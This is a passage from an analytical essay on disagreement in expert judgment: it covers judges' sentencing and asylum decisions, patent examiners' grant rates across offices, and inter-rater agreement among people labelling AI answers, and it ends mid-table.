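Inexperience isn't a good explanation for the disagreement either, judging by the New York results. Of the fifty judges, 32 (64%) had been on the bench for more than five years and the other 18 for less than three. The more experienced group gave at least half of the harshest sentences in all twenty cases and at least half of the most lenient in fourteen. Partridge and Eldridge's statistical test could have missed a modest effect of experience, since it could only detect a gap of around 40 percentage points or more, but long service clearly hadn't produced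 a consensus.

### Judges in the same building

Sentences in real cases also vary with the judge. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* (2021) covers 873 judges and the 301,326 defendants they sentenced between 2016 and 2020. TRAC, a data centre at Syracuse University, compares judges only within a courthouse, where courts say they assign criminal cases at random. In half of the 159 courthouses, the median sentences of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by at least 16 months. In Philadelphia, the medians of 23 judges ranged from zero to 64 months, and no single outlier accounted for the range. In Manhattan, whose judges had taken part in the 1974 experiment, the medians ranged from zero to 45 months.

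Seven courthouses had no gap between the highest and lowest judge's median, but judges with the same median can still disagree about individual defendants. The gap is also an imperfect measure because it tends to grow with the number of judges. TRAC warns that courts sometimes don't assign cases randomly, for instance when senior judges take on specialised work.

Gaps between judges remain even within one type of crime. In TRAC's *Prison Sentencing Patterns for Drug Offenses in U.S. District Courts* (2023), the median drug sentences of 17 San Diego judges ranged from 13 to 77.5 months, while those of five Tucson judges all fell between 17 and 24 months. San Diego's gap was only 12 months in a 2012 TRAC study, so agreement within a courthouse can change a good deal in a decade.

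The widest gaps are in the immigration courts, where judges decide whether to grant asylum. TRAC (2025) found that individual San Francisco judges' grant rates over six years ranged from 4.8% to 97.1%. If the two judges at the extremes had heard equivalent claims, they would have disagreed on at least 92% of them. Their claims probably weren't equivalent, because judges' caseloads differ in applicants' nationalities, access to lawyers and detention status, all of which affect the outcome. Policy also changed over the six years. In Fischman's figures from New York, one judge granted 2% of claims and another 89%. This is a fairer comparison because the figures cover a single nationality in a single year.

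Since then, grants of asylum have become rare. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) gives a national grant rate of 38.2% for August 2024 and 19.2% a year later. By June 2026 it was 5.5%, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Part of the change came from replacing judges. In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 resigned or lost their jobs, equal to about 38% of those serving at the end of 2024. But three-quarters of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026 also denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021.

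If judges grant 5.5% of claims on average, two judges with similar caseloads can disagree on at most about 11% of cases. Immigration judges must therefore agree far more often than they used to, simply because they now deny nearly every claim. They may be no better at agreeing on which applicants deserve asylum. Kappa corrects for this by discounting the agreement expected by chance at those grant rates.

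### Few judges are simply harsh or lenient

Partridge and Eldridge tested whether some judges are consistently harsher than others, as courthouse medians can suggest, so that a defendant's luck depends on which judge gets the case. They took the thirteen cases with the most responses, ranked the fifty judges in each from harshest (1) to most lenient (50), and compared each judge's rank across the cases.

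One judge ranked among roughly the eleven harshest in every case. A second was nearly as consistent, and a third was consistently lenient. Almost every other judge's rank rose and fell from case to case. Judge 33, whose average rank was 27, gave the most lenient sentence in one case and the second harshest in another. Of the 29 judges whose average rank was within three places of the middle, 26 were among the ten harshest in one case and the ten most lenient in another.

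If the judges' ranks were drawn at random from 1 to 50, each rank would have a standard deviation of about 14.4, and a judge's average over thirteen ranks would have one of 14.4/√13, or about 4. About 27 of the fifty averages would then fall within three places of the middle, and the actual number was 29. Apart from a few judges at the ends, general severity hardly affected where a judge ranked.

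Each judge saw each case only once, so we can't tell from the ranks whether the judges were consistent. Partridge and Eldridge pointed out that the judges needn't have been irrational, since each might have had a consistent approach that was lenient towards some defendants and harsh towards others. But judges who wavered at random would have produced much the same ranks.

Clancy and colleagues got further with their sixteen invented scenarios, because they varied the facts in a balanced way. Half the scenarios were bank robberies and half were frauds; half the offenders had long records and half had none; and so on. A judge who took fraud unusually seriously would therefore reveal it across the whole set. Their analysis of variance, which covers 208 of the 264 judges, divides the variation in prison terms like this:

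| Source of variation in prison time | Share |
|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 45% |
| Judge's general severity | 21% |
| Interactions | 34% |

The 21% is level noise. The 34% from interactions should all be pattern noise in the wide sense, which includes any inconsistency within a judge. Clancy and colleagues describe most of the interactions as being between a judge and a fact, and some as being between facts, as when a guilty plea helps an accomplice but not a ringleader. But their table suggests that the effects of facts alone are already counted separately, because it gives the facts of the case fifteen degrees of freedom, enough to account for every difference between the averages of sixteen scenarios. The same table implies a standard deviation of a little over four years among judges sentencing the same scenario, when the average sentence was seven years.

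General severity counts for more here than in the New York ranks, though still for less than judges' reactions to particular cases. Real judges who sit together show the same pattern. Henrik Sigstad's study of judicial panels, summarised by BI Norwegian Business School, covers more than 2,900 cases in five courts, including the US Supreme Court, a Norwegian appeal court and one in São Paulo. In up to half of the split cases, the votes didn't match the usual ranking of strict and lenient judges. A judge who is tough on drug offences might be lenient on white-collar crime, for example. The judges who voted for the tougher outcome were still generally the stricter ones, but strictness didn't predict individual votes very well.

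### Same facts, different aims

Careless judges would produce pattern noise too, so its size alone doesn't reveal a disagreement about values. The way it breaks down in Clancy and colleagues' survey is more informative. Of the 34 points, 22.8 came from judges responding differently to six specific facts:

| Judges differed in their response to | Points |
|---|---|
| Type of offence (robbery or fraud) | 11.7 |
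| Offender's record | 4.8 |
| Amount of money | 2.3 |
| Offender's age | 1.5 |
| Offender's role | 1.5 |
| Plea or trial | 1.0 |

A judge who wavered at random would seem to respond a little to every fact by chance. The 11.2 points outside the table roughly show how much. They cover the nine remaining independent ways of contrasting the sixteen scenarios, or about 1.2 points each. The figures for age, role and plea are close to 1.2, so they may be mostly luck. The figure for the type of offence is nearly ten times that baseline, and the figure for the offender's record is four times it. Some judges reliably thought bank robbery much worse than fraud and others reliably didn't, which doesn't look like carelessness.

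After a judge had sentenced all sixteen offenders, the interviewers also asked about the main goal of the sentence in four of the cases: deterring other people, deterring this offender, rehabilitation, incapacitation (keeping the offender where he can't do harm) or retribution. One scenario was a robber aged 18 to 24 with no record, who had followed the lead of others in a raid that seriously injured someone. Of the judges asked about him, 39% wanted mainly to deter others, 25% to rehabilitate him and 18% to deter him in particular, while 10% chose retribution and 8% incapacitation. A majority chose the same goal in only four of the sixteen scenarios.

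Judges who wanted to incapacitate an offender tended to give the longest sentences, and those who wanted to rehabilitate tended to give the shortest. This is close to a textbook case of value disagreement. Two judges can both read the file correctly and still disagree, because one sees a young man who can be rehabilitated and the other sees a chance to deter other robbers.

This evidence has weaknesses. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that the judges named their goals after choosing the sentences, so some may have picked a goal to fit the sentence they had already chosen. The researchers also counted some links between goal and sentence as significant at the 20% level, when the usual threshold is 5%. And with only seven facts per scenario, judges may have imagined different offenders. But missing facts can't explain all the disagreement, because the New York judges had full presentence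 reports and the Polish candidates had a hundred pages.

Judges also disagreed about how severe a punishment is. One judge might consider six months in prison worse than two years under supervision, while another might not. Two judges might also think a crime equally serious and still give different prison terms, because one regards a year in prison as a heavy punishment and the other doesn't. Clancy and colleagues traced 39% of the variation in an overall severity score to such differences. That number is probably inflated, since they built the score from each judge's own severity ratings. But the problem is real, and it can arise whenever people have to turn an opinion into a number, as a rater does when scoring an answer from 1 to 7.

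Among 116 judges, attitudes and region together accounted for about 40% of the variation in average prison terms. Conservative judges gave longer terms than liberal ones, and southern judges and those who put a high value on incapacitation gave longer terms than others. Years on the bench made no significant difference, which agrees with the New York result. The 40% figure is probably too high, because testing so many possible explanations will turn up some that fit by chance.

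The judges disagreed about many things at once, which matters for anyone hoping to fix the problem with sentencing guidelines. Partridge and Eldridge looked for one or two disputes that could explain the differences, using ten further reports, most of which went out in two versions that differed in a single respect. In one case, half the judges read that several of the defendant's earlier arrests had led to convictions, and the other half read that nearly all had ended in dismissal. The second group gave markedly lighter sentences, but disagreed among themselves as much as the first group did. In another case, 19 of 47 judges would have reduced the sentence if the defendant had pleaded guilty, and 24 would have changed nothing. Settling that question wouldn't have narrowed the overall range much either.

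### Split votes in Strasbourg

Judges on the European Court of Human Rights seem to disagree far less often. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected the judges' votes on 17,604 questions of whether a state had violated a particular article of the human rights convention. Only about 7% of the votes were split. In the court's usual seven-judge chambers, only one judge dissented in around 60% of the split votes.

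These results don't show that judges in Strasbourg agree more than judges in New York, because the Strasbourg judges answer a yes-or-no question and deliberate first, and seven people are much more likely to be unanimous than forty-five. Xu and colleagues expected the Strasbourg judges to be more divided in "key cases", which often raise new legal issues, but found slightly less division. One possible explanation is that the court chooses key cases after deciding them and prefers those on which its judges agreed.

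Votes were a little more evenly divided when the accused state was a well-regarded democracy. Xu and colleagues report the same for vulnerable applicants, such as people with special needs for protection, but that finding is less certain because their test statistic, 1.89, would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.06, not the 0.006 they print. They conclude that judges disagree more about how the law applies to the facts than about what the law is, especially in politically sensitive settings. The differences are small and the measures are crude, so this conclusion is only a reasonable guess.

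### Hungry judges

Popular accounts often give a simpler explanation. In *Why different judges give dramatically different punishments*, Horan asks readers to imagine a judge whose decisions depend on the time of day or whether lunch has arrived. The best-known evidence is Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso's 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings. They found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session, then jumped back after a food break.

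Critics soon objected that the order of the hearings wasn't random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard reported that prisoners without lawyers, who win less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for this. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that sensible timekeeping could produce part of the drop in favourable rulings. These rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will seem harsher as lunch approaches. Hunger may still have some effect, but probably a much smaller one than appears in the famous graph. It also can't explain why some of Clancy and colleagues' judges consistently treated robbery as far worse than fraud, since hunger would affect their decisions on both.

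## How far apart are patent examiners, and why?

An American patent examiner mainly has to decide whether an invention is novel and whether it is non-obvious. It is novel unless a single earlier patent or publication already covers it. It is non-obvious unless what was already known would have made it obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. Obviousness takes longer to judge because the examiner has to start from a document that covers part of the invention, find others that supply the rest, and decide whether combining them was an obvious step. An application describes what the patent would cover in numbered statements called claims, and Oppenheimer (2025) calls obviousness the most common reason for rejecting one. Of the 1.4 million applications that Frakes and Wasserman (2014) collected for *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid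 Patents?*, 72% drew at least one obviousness rejection and 56% at least one for lack of novelty. Applicants usually respond by narrowing or defending their claims, and 68% of the applications ended in a patent.

The US patent office sends each application to an art unit, a team of perhaps eight to twenty examiners who work on one technology. The team's supervisor assigns it to one examiner, who spends about nineteen hours on it over several years. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't state a reason for refusing has to grant the patent.

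### Grant rates inside one office

Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Patent Trial and Appeal Board's Consistency-Enhancing Function*, studied over four million decisions by more than 15,000 examiners. The average examiner granted about 67% of applications, with a standard deviation among examiners of about 20 percentage points. To see how much of this variation was luck, Frakes and Wasserman simulated the decisions, giving every application the same 67% chance of being granted. The simulated grant rates varied far less, because luck alone would typically move an examiner with about 260 decisions, the average in these data, only about three points from 67%.

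Some of the spread arises because grant rates differ between fields of technology. Frakes and Wasserman adjusted for the field, the year, the size of the applicant, and the examiner's experience and pay grade. The spread narrowed somewhat but was still much wider than chance would produce. Lemley and Sampat compared examiners within the same art unit. In *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate* (2008), which covers 9,744 applications filed in January 2001, the most experienced examiners had a grant rate about 12 percentage points higher than the least experienced.

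Such comparisons assume that examiners in a unit receive similar applications. Supervisors told Lemley and Sampat that they considered technical knowledge and workload when assigning applications, but not whether an invention seemed to deserve a patent. Lemley and Sampat also checked 2,694 applications filed in both the United States and Europe. The European office was no more likely to grant the ones that had gone to experienced American examiners, so those examiners don't seem to have received better inventions.

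Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, tested the assumption on 2.7 million applications and rejected it. Examiners specialise even within a unit, and the more alike the wording of two applications, the more likely they were to go to the same person. The specialists also granted less. They may be better at finding earlier inventions, or their corner of the technology may attract weaker applications, and without random assignment it is hard to tell which. However, Righi and Simcoe found no sign that supervisors steered the broadest or most important applications to particular examiners. A gap of two or three points between colleagues could easily be due to specialisation, then, but it seems unlikely to account for most of a spread this wide. (These results may not describe current practice, since the office has been automating assignment, according to IPWatchdog's *The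 USPTO's Increased Automation of Patent Assignments is Good for the Patent System* (2022).)

### One invention, five offices

As with judges, examiners' grant rates only loosely limit how much they might disagree. Two examiners who each grant 67% of the same applications might disagree on anywhere from 0% to 66% of them. In *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder*, De Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring disagreement by following the same inventions through the European, US, Korean, Japanese and Chinese patent offices.

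De Rassenfosse and colleagues started from first filings made worldwide between 2000 and 2006 and looked for matching applications at the five offices. They left out applications that inventors had merged or split, so that each remaining set covered the same technical content. This gave them 408,133 inventions that at least two offices had examined, and more than a million decisions. Many applicants to the European office withdraw after a discouraging search report, and the researchers counted these withdrawals as refusals.

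The offices reached conflicting decisions on 31% of the inventions. For 25% of the inventions that the US office granted, at least one other office refused a patent. Among inventions examined by exactly two offices, the two agreed 72% of the time. Two decisions drawn at random from the same pool would match 70% of the time, because the offices grant most applications. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.08, partly because the offices differ in overall strictness. The Chinese office granted 96% of its applications in the sample and the Japanese office 72%.

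De Rassenfosse and colleagues wanted to separate that difference in strictness from inconsistency within each office. They assumed that every invention $i$ has a single level of merit, $c_i$, which is the same wherever the inventor applies. Each office $j$ has a bar, $\tau_j$, and each decision also contains an element of chance, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, such as an examiner's mood or reading of the law. Leaving aside some adjustments, the office grants the patent if

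$$c_i + \varepsilon_{ij} \ge \tau_j$$

The adjustments are for local applicants, the office of first filing, the filing route and the number of claims. Measured in standard deviations of the chance element, the US bar is 0.90 and the Japanese bar is 2.40. An invention exactly at the Japanese bar has a 50% chance of a patent in Japan and about a 93% chance in the United States.

In this model, an office makes a mistake when it grants a patent to an invention below its own bar or refuses one above it. If the US office grants a patent and the Japanese office refuses it, the invention's merit may lie between the lower US bar and the higher Japanese one, in which case both offices followed their own standards. If the Japanese office grants the patent and the US office refuses it, at least one of them must have departed from its standard, unless one of the adjustments explains the result.

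By this estimate, different standards account for two-thirds of the inventions with conflicting decisions, and the other third involve a mistake. The 25.2% of US grants that another office refused consist of 19.2 points due to the lower US bar, 4.8 due to mistakes by other offices and 1.2 due to mistakes by the US office. No office granted more than 10% of its patents in breach of its own standard. The table gives the figures for all five offices. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of each office's refusals that the model classifies as mistakes.

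| Office | Grant rate | Estimated bar | Grants refused elsewhere | Grants below own bar | Refusals above own bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 72% | 2.40 | 13.9% | 9.5% | 8% |
| Europe | 77% | 1.84 | 21.3% | 6.2% | 15% |
| Korea | 84% | 1.21 | 25.7% | 2.5% | 40% |
| United States | 91% | 0.90 | 25.2% | 1.2% | 59% |
| China | 96% | 0 | 26.9% | 0.2% | 73% |

The US office looks much less consistent in the last column than in the one before it. It rarely refused an application in this sample, but by the model's estimate, more than half of those refusals were wrong. The 1.2% figure doesn't show this. An office with a low bar sees few applications that fall below it, so most of its mistakes are refusals.

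### How far to trust the split

Matching applications are only nearly identical. They averaged 17.8 claims in the United States and 10.3 in Japan, although fees and drafting customs explain some of the difference. De Rassenfosse and colleagues adjust for the number of claims but not for their content. The estimated bar therefore includes everything an office does systematically, from its legal test to the thoroughness of its searches. A higher bar in Japan needn't mean that Japanese examiners have a stricter idea of what is obvious.

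A more serious problem is that nobody can observe an invention's merit. The model estimates it from two to five decisions, then uses that estimate to classify the same decisions as correct or mistaken. If a careless American examiner grants a patent that the US office would normally refuse, and the Japanese office refuses it, the model will tend to place the invention's merit between the two offices' standards and attribute the disagreement to the lower US standard. When all the offices agree, the model counts no mistakes. The share of decisions that break an office's own standard is therefore probably higher than these estimates.

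The model also assumes that each office applies a single bar to every application, which has the opposite effect. If the Korean office were consistently tough on software and easy on chemistry, some of its decisions would look like mistakes. Some decisions by an examiner who is always lenient would too. The model's "mistakes" therefore include level noise and pattern noise as well as slips.

All the offices can also make the same mistake. De Rassenfosse and colleagues discuss a study in which courts invalidated half of the 299 litigated patents, a far higher share than their own estimates would suggest. Few patents reach trial, and those that do tend to be doubtful, so their invalidation rate doesn't represent patents in general. But a company accused of infringement has a strong reason to find an old document that every examiner overlooked.

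The low rate of mistakes also seems inconsistent with the wide spread among American examiners. One reason is that the five-office sample contains fewer of the cases where the choice of examiner matters most. Inventors file abroad mainly for their more valuable inventions, and the US office granted 91% of the applications in the sample, against about 67% overall. Two examiners who each grant 91% of the same applications can disagree on at most 18% of them.

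### Two teams with the same answers

Two teams labelling AI answers can differ for the same two reasons as two patent offices. One team's guidelines may be stricter, or each team may apply its own guidelines inconsistently. Suppose both teams label the same 1,000 answers, and team A rejects 300 while team B rejects 100. If B's 100 are all among A's 300, A may be stricter, and the developer can fix that by choosing one standard for both teams. But if B rejected 40 answers that A accepted, the teams disagree on 280 answers, and a difference in strictness can't explain those 40.

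Those 40 could be slips, or the teams could care about different things, with A objecting mainly to rudeness and B to factual errors. To find out, the developer can have several people in each team label the same answers. If teammates agree with one another but not with the other team, the cause is probably something each team shares, such as its guidelines or training. If teammates disagree with one another about as often as with the other team, rewriting one team's guidelines to match the other's won't help much. De Rassenfosse and colleagues couldn't check this, because each office examined each invention only once.

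### Less time, more patents

One cause of the spread among American examiners is how much time they have. The office expects an examiner to work faster after each promotion, by roughly 10 to 15%. On the government's pay scale, an examiner of artificial intelligence applications has 45.1 hours at grade 7 and 23.4 hours at grade 14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2. Since an examiner who finds no reason to refuse has to grant, a shortage of time should lead to more patents. (A rater paid by the item may be tempted to hurry too, but a rushed rater has no such default answer.)

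Frakes and Wasserman tested this in their 2014 paper by following the same examiners through promotions between 2002 and 2012. Because they compared each examiner with their earlier self, the results can't come from generous examiners being more likely to win promotion. Between grades 7 and 14, an examiner's grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. The rate jumped at promotions rather than rising steadily between them. Promoted examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer obviousness rejections, which are the most time-consuming kind. Owners were less likely to renew patents granted by promoted examiners, and other inventors cited those patents less, which suggests that the extra patents were worth less.

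Besides changing the time allowance, the last two steps of promotion free examiners, first partly and then fully, from having a senior colleague approve their decisions. In the analysis that controls for years of experience, the grant rate rose by 5.0 points up to the ordinary grade 13, when only the time allowance had changed, and by another 5.8 points over the last two steps. Lighter supervision could therefore account for up to about half of the total increase, but the earlier rise is still good evidence that time matters.

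The same analysis changes how to interpret Lemley and Sampat's result on experience. They compared different examiners at one point in time, so their veterans also had less time per application and had chosen to stay. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners and controlled for promotions. They found that the grant rate rose by about 8 percentage points in an examiner's first few years, then fell back, and after fourteen years was about where it had started.

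### The year of hiring

Examiners also seem to keep habits from their first years at the office. In *Patent Office Cohorts*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016) compared the grant rates of examiners hired in different years, using applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Examiners hired in 1993 granted 84% of applications, and those hired in 2010 granted 45%. Much of that gap comes from differences in experience, pay grade, technology and the years in which the two groups worked. After adjusting for these, a gap of about 11 points remained between the 1993 group and those hired in the late 2000s.

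The adjustment is difficult because an examiner's experience equals the current year minus the year of hiring, so the effects of the three can't be fully separated without a further assumption. Frakes and Wasserman grouped years of experience into bands, which makes the calculation possible, but the result depends partly on how the years are grouped.

The timing fits their explanation, though. The office had a permissive culture in the 1990s and began a campaign for stricter examination in 2003 and 2004. Everyone's grant rate fell during the campaign, but examiners hired in the 1990s still granted more often than newcomers. Examiners hired in 2003 had a grant rate about 5 percentage points lower than those hired in 2002.

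A change in training provides a second test. In 2006, about half of the 1,218 new examiners attended an eight-month academy, while the rest took the old two-week course. The academy group's grant rate was 2.3 percentage points lower over the following years, as one would expect if longer training passed on more of the strict culture of the time. The office assigned examiners to the academy by technical field rather than at random, so the comparison depends on how well it adjusts for field. The result still counts against the idea that the office simply hired different sorts of people in different years, since both groups joined in the same year.

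If this is right, announcing a new policy won't bring everyone to the same standard, because people trained under the old one will only partly follow it. A company that rewrites its labelling guidelines could get a similar split between old and new raters. But time allowances and hiring years can't explain all of the spread between examiners, which was still wide in Frakes and Wasserman's 2019 paper after adjusting for pay grade and experience.

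### Novelty, obviousness and experience

*The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes* (Schuster, 2023) measured the noise in novelty and obviousness rejections, using a method based on Kahneman's work, and found no significant difference between them. One would expect more agreement about novelty, since it depends on a single earlier document, while obviousness depends on what a skilled person would have thought of. Novelty rejections varied less among more experienced examiners, but obviousness rejections varied more. Perhaps examiners learn to recognise a matching document in much the same way, while each gradually forms a personal view of what counts as obvious. That is a guess, but it fits the judges in New York, whose long service hadn't brought them to a consensus either.

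Schuster also found that strict examiners matched the European office's decision on the same invention more often, and took this as evidence that strict examiners were more often correct. This assumes the European decision is correct. De Rassenfosse and colleagues estimate that Europe's standard for granting patents is well above the American one, so strict American examiners may match European decisions more often simply because their own standard is closer to Europe's.

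### Appeals and second looks

Applicants can appeal a refusal to a board inside the US patent office, where at least three administrative judges review the examiner's decision. Frakes and Wasserman asked in 2019 whether these appeals reduce the differences between examiners. Examiners in the strictest quarter were about 29 percentage points more likely than those in the most lenient quarter to have the board reverse at least one of their refusals. This was partly because they refused more applications, but each of their final refusals was also more likely to be reversed. After a first reversal, an examiner's grant rate went up by nearly two percentage points. The increase began when the applicant filed the appeal, before the board ruled, which suggests that the appeal led to it.

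Until late 2012 the board offered no effective way to challenge a grant, so it could correct strict examiners but do little about lenient ones. Other companies can now ask it to cancel a patent, but the effect on examiners has been weaker. Two years after a first challenge, an examiner's grant rate was down by about half a point, which could be chance, and after a little over three years it was down by about 1.5 points. Frakes and Wasserman suggest this is because examiners have to defend a refusal in writing and issue the patent if they lose, whereas the board doesn't send them its decision when it cancels a patent they granted. The board also decided far fewer challenges to grants in 2017 (about 1,500) than appeals against refusals (over 14,000).

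Frakes and Wasserman conclude that the board makes examiners more consistent, and it probably does, a little. But they infer this from the direction in which individual examiners moved and don't show that the overall spread shrank. A shift of two points is small compared with a standard deviation of 20. In addition, 64% of all examiners in the data had been reversed at least once, so reversals aren't confined to the strictest examiners.

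In 2000, the patent office also introduced a "second pair of eyes" review for certain business-method patents, described in *Patent Examination Priorities* (Meurer, 2009). A second examiner rechecked applications that the first had allowed, but not those the first had refused, so this kind of review can only lower the grant rate.

It may even increase disagreement. Suppose every examiner would independently grant a certain application with probability $p$. If two examiners each decide it alone, they disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. With a second reviewer who can veto a grant, the probability of a patent falls to $p^2$, and two such pairs of examiners disagree with probability $2p^2(1-p^2)$. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

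$$\frac{2p^2(1-p^2)}{2p(1-p)} = p(1+p)$$

This is greater than 1 whenever $p$ is above about 0.62. For an application that 90% of examiners would grant, the veto raises the chance of disagreement from 18% to 31%. For one that 30% would grant, it lowers the chance from 42% to 16%, mostly because both examiners in a pair now usually refuse. Real reviewers know that a colleague has already approved the application and often agree, which makes both effects smaller. A labelling team that rechecks only the answers its raters approved would face the same problem. Rechecking a random sample of approvals and rejections would at least show mistakes in both directions.

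## How much do human raters of AI answers disagree, and why?

Two people who compare the same pair of AI answers usually pick the same one 60 to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI published some of the first figures. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers and hired raters chose the best of four short texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the hired raters only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters compared two summaries at a time and agreed with one another on 72% of pairs. The researchers, who knew the project from the inside, agreed with one another about as often, on 73% of a sample.

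*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The raters whose choices trained it had taken a screening test, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who hadn't taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test doesn't seem to explain the agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a figure of about 63% at Anthropic, which the company's researchers called poor. But this figure measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, and Anthropic had picked its regular workers for the quality of their conversations, not for how often they agreed with others.

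| Who was compared | Options | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers, 2019 | 4 | 60% | 0.47 |
| OpenAI researchers and raters, sentiment, 2019 | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI researchers and raters, summaries, 2019 | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI summary raters, 2020 | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT training raters, 2022 | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT second group, 2022 | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
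| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers, 2022 | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

The last column, calculated from the published percentages, treats all options as equally likely and ignores ties. By this measure, the 60% agreement from 2019 is about as good as the 73% from 2020, because the 2019 raters chose among four texts, and two people doing that would match by chance only a quarter of the time.

Studies also treat ties differently. OpenAI left out comparisons of summaries in which someone was indifferent, which probably raises the agreement rate. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gave two raters half a point when only one of them declared a tie, and their agreement was 72%. The same raters agreed 84% of the time on the separate question of whether an answer was acceptable.

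### What developers remove before they count

Newer datasets often have three or more raters per item, and their kappas range from 0.27 to 0.89. Much of that range depends on which labels the developers removed before measuring agreement. The highest figure comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for which Nvidia collected three to five labels per pair. Nvidia kept only the three labels that agreed most, then dropped every pair on which those three still differed widely.

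If five raters chose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three would always agree. A developer who kept only the three most similar votes would therefore record perfect agreement on every pair of answers. Nvidia's scale had six steps instead of two, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

For *HelpSteer2*, an earlier Nvidia dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) began with a kappa of 0.47 for helpfulness. It rose to 0.71 after they clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest scores for each answer and removed raters who often disagreed with others. It reached 0.79 after they dropped the answers that raters still disagreed about. Altogether, the team and its contractor excluded about half of all the labels.

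Zhang and colleagues' *Diverging Preferences*, the fullest study of why raters disagree, found agreement of 0.39 in the unfiltered HelpSteer2 labels. Filtering explains only part of the gap, because the study measured agreement on the difference between two scores, which contains the noise of both. In MultiPref, another dataset, agreement was 0.27.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports about 80% agreement between people's rankings and those of a GPT-5 model that OpenAI had told to apply its Model Spec. This figure doesn't measure agreement between human raters. If it refers to pairs of answers, two people who each match the model 80% of the time could match each other anywhere from 60 to 100% of the time.

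| Dataset | Raters | Task | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 189, four per pair | Choose the better answer, or a tie | Weighted kappa 0.27, unfiltered |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000, three to five per answer | Score each answer in five steps | Weighted kappa 0.47 at first, 0.79 after filtering |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400, three to five per pair | Choose the better answer in six steps | Weighted kappa 0.89 after filtering |
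| Collective alignment | About 1,000 | Rank four answers to a contested prompt | About 80% agreement with an AI model |

The weighted kappas count large gaps more heavily than small ones, so they aren't comparable with the kappas for the early datasets either.

### Slips, muddled questions and near-ties

Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the material, the task and the rater, and point out that these interact. For example, raters with different backgrounds may disagree about an ambiguous sentence.

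The simplest cause of disagreement is carelessness. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The researchers discarded 151 of the 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. Haste can also make raters agree. Anthropic didn't expect its crowdworkers to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. A rater who tries such a link will disagree with one who doesn't, but two raters who both skip it may agree on the worse answer.

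Disagreement caused by unclear tasks is hard to separate from disagreement caused by different values. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 61.7% of the time when a single label had to cover both helpfulness and safety. When they judged the two separately, agreement rose to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. The separate questions may have been clearer, but they also didn't require raters to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Someone still has to make that decision when combining the labels.

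Raters sometimes agree more about safety than about helpfulness. In *RMB* (2024), students who had first read a list of features to look for agreed on 86% of harmlessness comparisons and 70% of helpfulness comparisons.

Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified points such as whether an answer's coherence depends on earlier turns in the conversation. The kappa for coherence was still only 0.43 after all the filtering, probably in part because nearly every answer was coherent, which tends to lower kappa. A developer can also pursue agreement too far. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recounts a UCLA project that classified violence on television. Its raters agreed well, but the results put a show of funny home videos in the same category as a crime series.

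Raters also disagree when the answers are nearly equal. In OpenAI's work on summaries, agreement was about 65% when the least proficient raters compared two outputs of the same model, and about 85% under the best conditions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether criteria written by members of the public could predict which answers people would prefer. The answer that scored higher on these criteria won only a little over 60% of individual comparisons, but the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. People were ranking an answer against two rewrites of it, so many of the choices must have been close.

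A company's raters may also share a habit of giving strong or weak verdicts. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one contractor mostly called an answer "better", while those from another more often chose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the contractors trained their staff differently, but the second group also worked on different prompts in different languages.

### The taxonomy in *Diverging Preferences*

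Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of answers as divided if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

In each dataset, the researchers read 100 random pairs of answers that raters had disagreed about. They identified ten causes of disagreement and grouped them into four classes. To test the scheme, three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappas were just under 0.6, so they only partly agreed about why the raters had disagreed.

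| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
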